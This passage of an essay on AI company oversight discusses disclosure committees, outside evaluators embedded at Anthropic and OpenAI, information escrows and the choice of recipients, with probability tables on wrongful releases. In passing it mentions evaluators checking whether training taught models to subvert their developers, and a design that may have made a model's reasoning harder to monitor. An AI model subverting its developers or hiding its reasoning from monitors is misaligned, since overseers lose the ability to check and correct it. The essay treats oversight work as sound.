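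Navaie wrote the template for research that its authors mean to publish, so applying it to insiders is an inference. It would make the employer's error in particular harder to commit. A company that wanted to withhold the two refusal rates from the misreported test would have to name somebody who could misuse them, and the template has no line for damage to the company's reputation. The first two parts would be easy to complete for the exact requests that broke the model, and the third would lead the committee towards sharing those requests with developers who could fix the weakness.

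The committee is not fully independent, because a company's internal safety team can take the outside expert's place if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, and every member might then be an employee. The procedure requires a named outside reviewer only for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk or claims that would justify releasing a model or setting policy. A company can also avoid the procedure by never writing up an embarrassing test, which leaves nothing to restrict or log.

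Repeated challenges could bring back the unilateralist's curse. If each committee wrongly releases a harmful item 16% of the time, and an objector can ask for a second opinion, the chance of a mistaken release rises to 29%, and it would keep rising with a third and a fourth. The right to challenge is still worth having where the first committee leans towards secrecy, but the number of challenges should be limited.

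Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie tested a scoring scheme for published papers but not the committee. In a small pilot for the same project, none of ten papers on AI alignment cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, which suggests that outside checking is unusual.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to his company (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared the arrangement to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise.

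An evaluator with that access could find the log of the misreported test without anyone disclosing it. An employee who pointed it out would be telling someone the company had authorised to hear it. Nobody would have to be the first to speak to an outsider, and one team that had seen the evidence would decide what to publish.

Anthropic gave details later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic conceded that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators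 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The hardest point was what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A few days later, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR, the nonprofit that had examined the Hugging Face attack. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the withheld information.

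Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the middle tier will be able to publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The agreements limit publication, as described earlier, and thezvi thinks they also give narrower access than Altman had promised. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers. METR can set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi still welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced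 OpenAI to sign them.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic would be unable to silence the METR team, which is true of any one report. Gyges, writing before Anthropic had announced the terms, argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit. An evaluator who hopes for another year of access also has a reason to phrase findings gently, as an employee with shares does.

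Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Excluding architecture protects METR from suspicion if a design leaks. But the dispute over OpenAI's Astra was about a design that may have made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator with METR's access might notice that a similar change had made the reasoning less readable without being able to find out why.

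Employees also have to be willing to talk. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues feared their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Permission to speak to an evaluator does little for employees who doubt it will protect them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the scheme "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

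### Reports that wait for a second person

With an escrow, disclosure depends on how many insiders think it is wise, not on the intermediary's own judgment. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, describes intermediaries who hold sensitive information and forward it only under conditions the sender set in advance. The paper's main concern is that the first person to speak takes the greatest risk. For example, someone who has been sexually harassed could deposit a complaint to be forwarded only if another person complains about the same harasser. Callisto, a nonprofit, built a system on this principle for survivors of sexual assault at American universities.

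In the case of the failed safety test, each employee who favours disclosure would deposit a report, and the escrow would send the reports to a regulator or publish them once it held enough. The table shows how often the reports would be released with five employees. The first two rows use the usual assumptions that errors are independent and everyone is free to report. The next two assume that half the variance of each person's error comes from a shared source. In the last two, errors are independent again, but only half of the people who favour disclosure dare to report.

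| | One report needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item (V* = −1) comes out | 58% | 18% | 3% |
| Helpful item (V* = +1) comes out | nearly 100% | 99.7% | 97% |
| Harmful, half the error shared | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| Helpful, half the error shared | 98.5% | 95% | 89% |
| Harmful, half dare to file | 34% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Helpful, half dare to file | 93% | 70% | 35% |

Under the usual assumptions, asking for a second report prevents more than two thirds of the harmful disclosures and has almost no downside. Asking for three has the same effect as a majority vote among the colleagues, except that nobody has to reveal a position to the others. Employees also don't have to calculate a threshold, because one person's report is decisive only if two colleagues have filed and two have not. That split isn't evidence either way, so each employee can act on their own estimate.

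Shared errors weaken this protection, as they weaken a vote among colleagues. They raise the chance that a harmful item gets three reports from 3% to 11%. Requiring the second report to come from another team or another company would restore some of the protection.

Fear does more damage to the helpful disclosures. If only half of the supporters dare to file, a rule requiring three reports loses nearly two thirds of those disclosures. But an escrow is meant to reduce fear, because it doesn't release a report that has no match. Suppose that one supporter in ten would speak out alone, while half would file in an escrow that requires two reports. A helpful item would then come out 70% of the time instead of 36%, and a harmful one 5% of the time instead of 8%. The proportions are invented, but they show that an escrow could reduce both kinds of error, which deferring to colleagues can't do where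 fear is strong.

The number of reports required before release has to suit the size of the group. If thirty engineers know the training method, about five of them will wrongly favour publishing it at V* = −1, and an escrow agent that requires two reports would publish it 96% of the time. The agent seldom knows how many people hold a piece of information, so it can't easily decide how many reports to require.

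Matching reports is also harder than it is for harassment. Two people who accuse the same man give the same name, but two engineers may describe the same test so differently that nobody notices the connection. A standard form with fields for the model, the date and the type of problem would help. It could also keep dangerous details out of the escrow's files, since the agent only needs to know which test an employee means.

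Some reports will never have a match. The only engineer who saw the log before it was deleted could wait forever, and several of the six witnesses to the misreported test may be implicated and unwilling to file. The curse doesn't arise when only one person knows, so an escrow should let that person send the report on without waiting. A company could also abuse the system by having a loyal employee file a false report to find out whether another exists. The agent should therefore tell the regulator about a match before telling the people who filed.

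### When the recipient is the weak point

A recipient may lack the power to act. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but that law doesn't let the office stop a dangerous release that is legal. METR can publish a finding but can't halt a training run. Such a recipient is still useful if it can inform others who have the power to act, and an insider should find out whether it can before choosing a route.

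Official routes are also slow. Three months may be an acceptable wait when the concern is a training method that will still be dangerous afterwards, but it's too long when the concern is a false refusal rate and a hospital will install the model next week. The insider can state in the report the date after which an answer would be too late. This gives officials a reason to read it early, and gives the insider a stronger case for going further if they don't.

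Every official who reads a report can also leak it. At V* = −2, the chance that at least one of five employees publishes a harmful item is 11%. If ten officials also read the report and were as free to speak as the employees, the chance that at least one of the fifteen people publishes it would be 29%. The officials' duties of secrecy should keep the real figure lower. The insider can lower it further by describing the danger and sharing the method only if the regulator needs it. LawAI recommends a formal government channel run by an agency with experience handling such material.

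An insider who can choose among many recipients may bring the curse back. If one regulator declines to publish, the insider can try another, then reporters, until somebody agrees, so the most optimistic recipient decides. With five employees and three unbiased recipients, a harmful item (V* = −1) becomes public 23% of the time, compared with 9% when there is only one recipient. With ten recipients, the figure rises to 48%, close to the 58% when employees publish on their own.

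A rule that only one office may receive reports would prevent this, but that office might be biased towards the companies. If it undervalued every disclosure by one unit, it would publish a helpful item only half the time. Three offices with the same bias would publish 87% of helpful items and less than 4% of harmful ones. A short, fixed list of recipients is therefore safer than a single recipient whose independence is in doubt. Insiders could limit the remaining danger by telling each recipient who has already declined and why. A second regulator who knows that the first studied the report and refused to publish it has a good reason to look harder before publishing.
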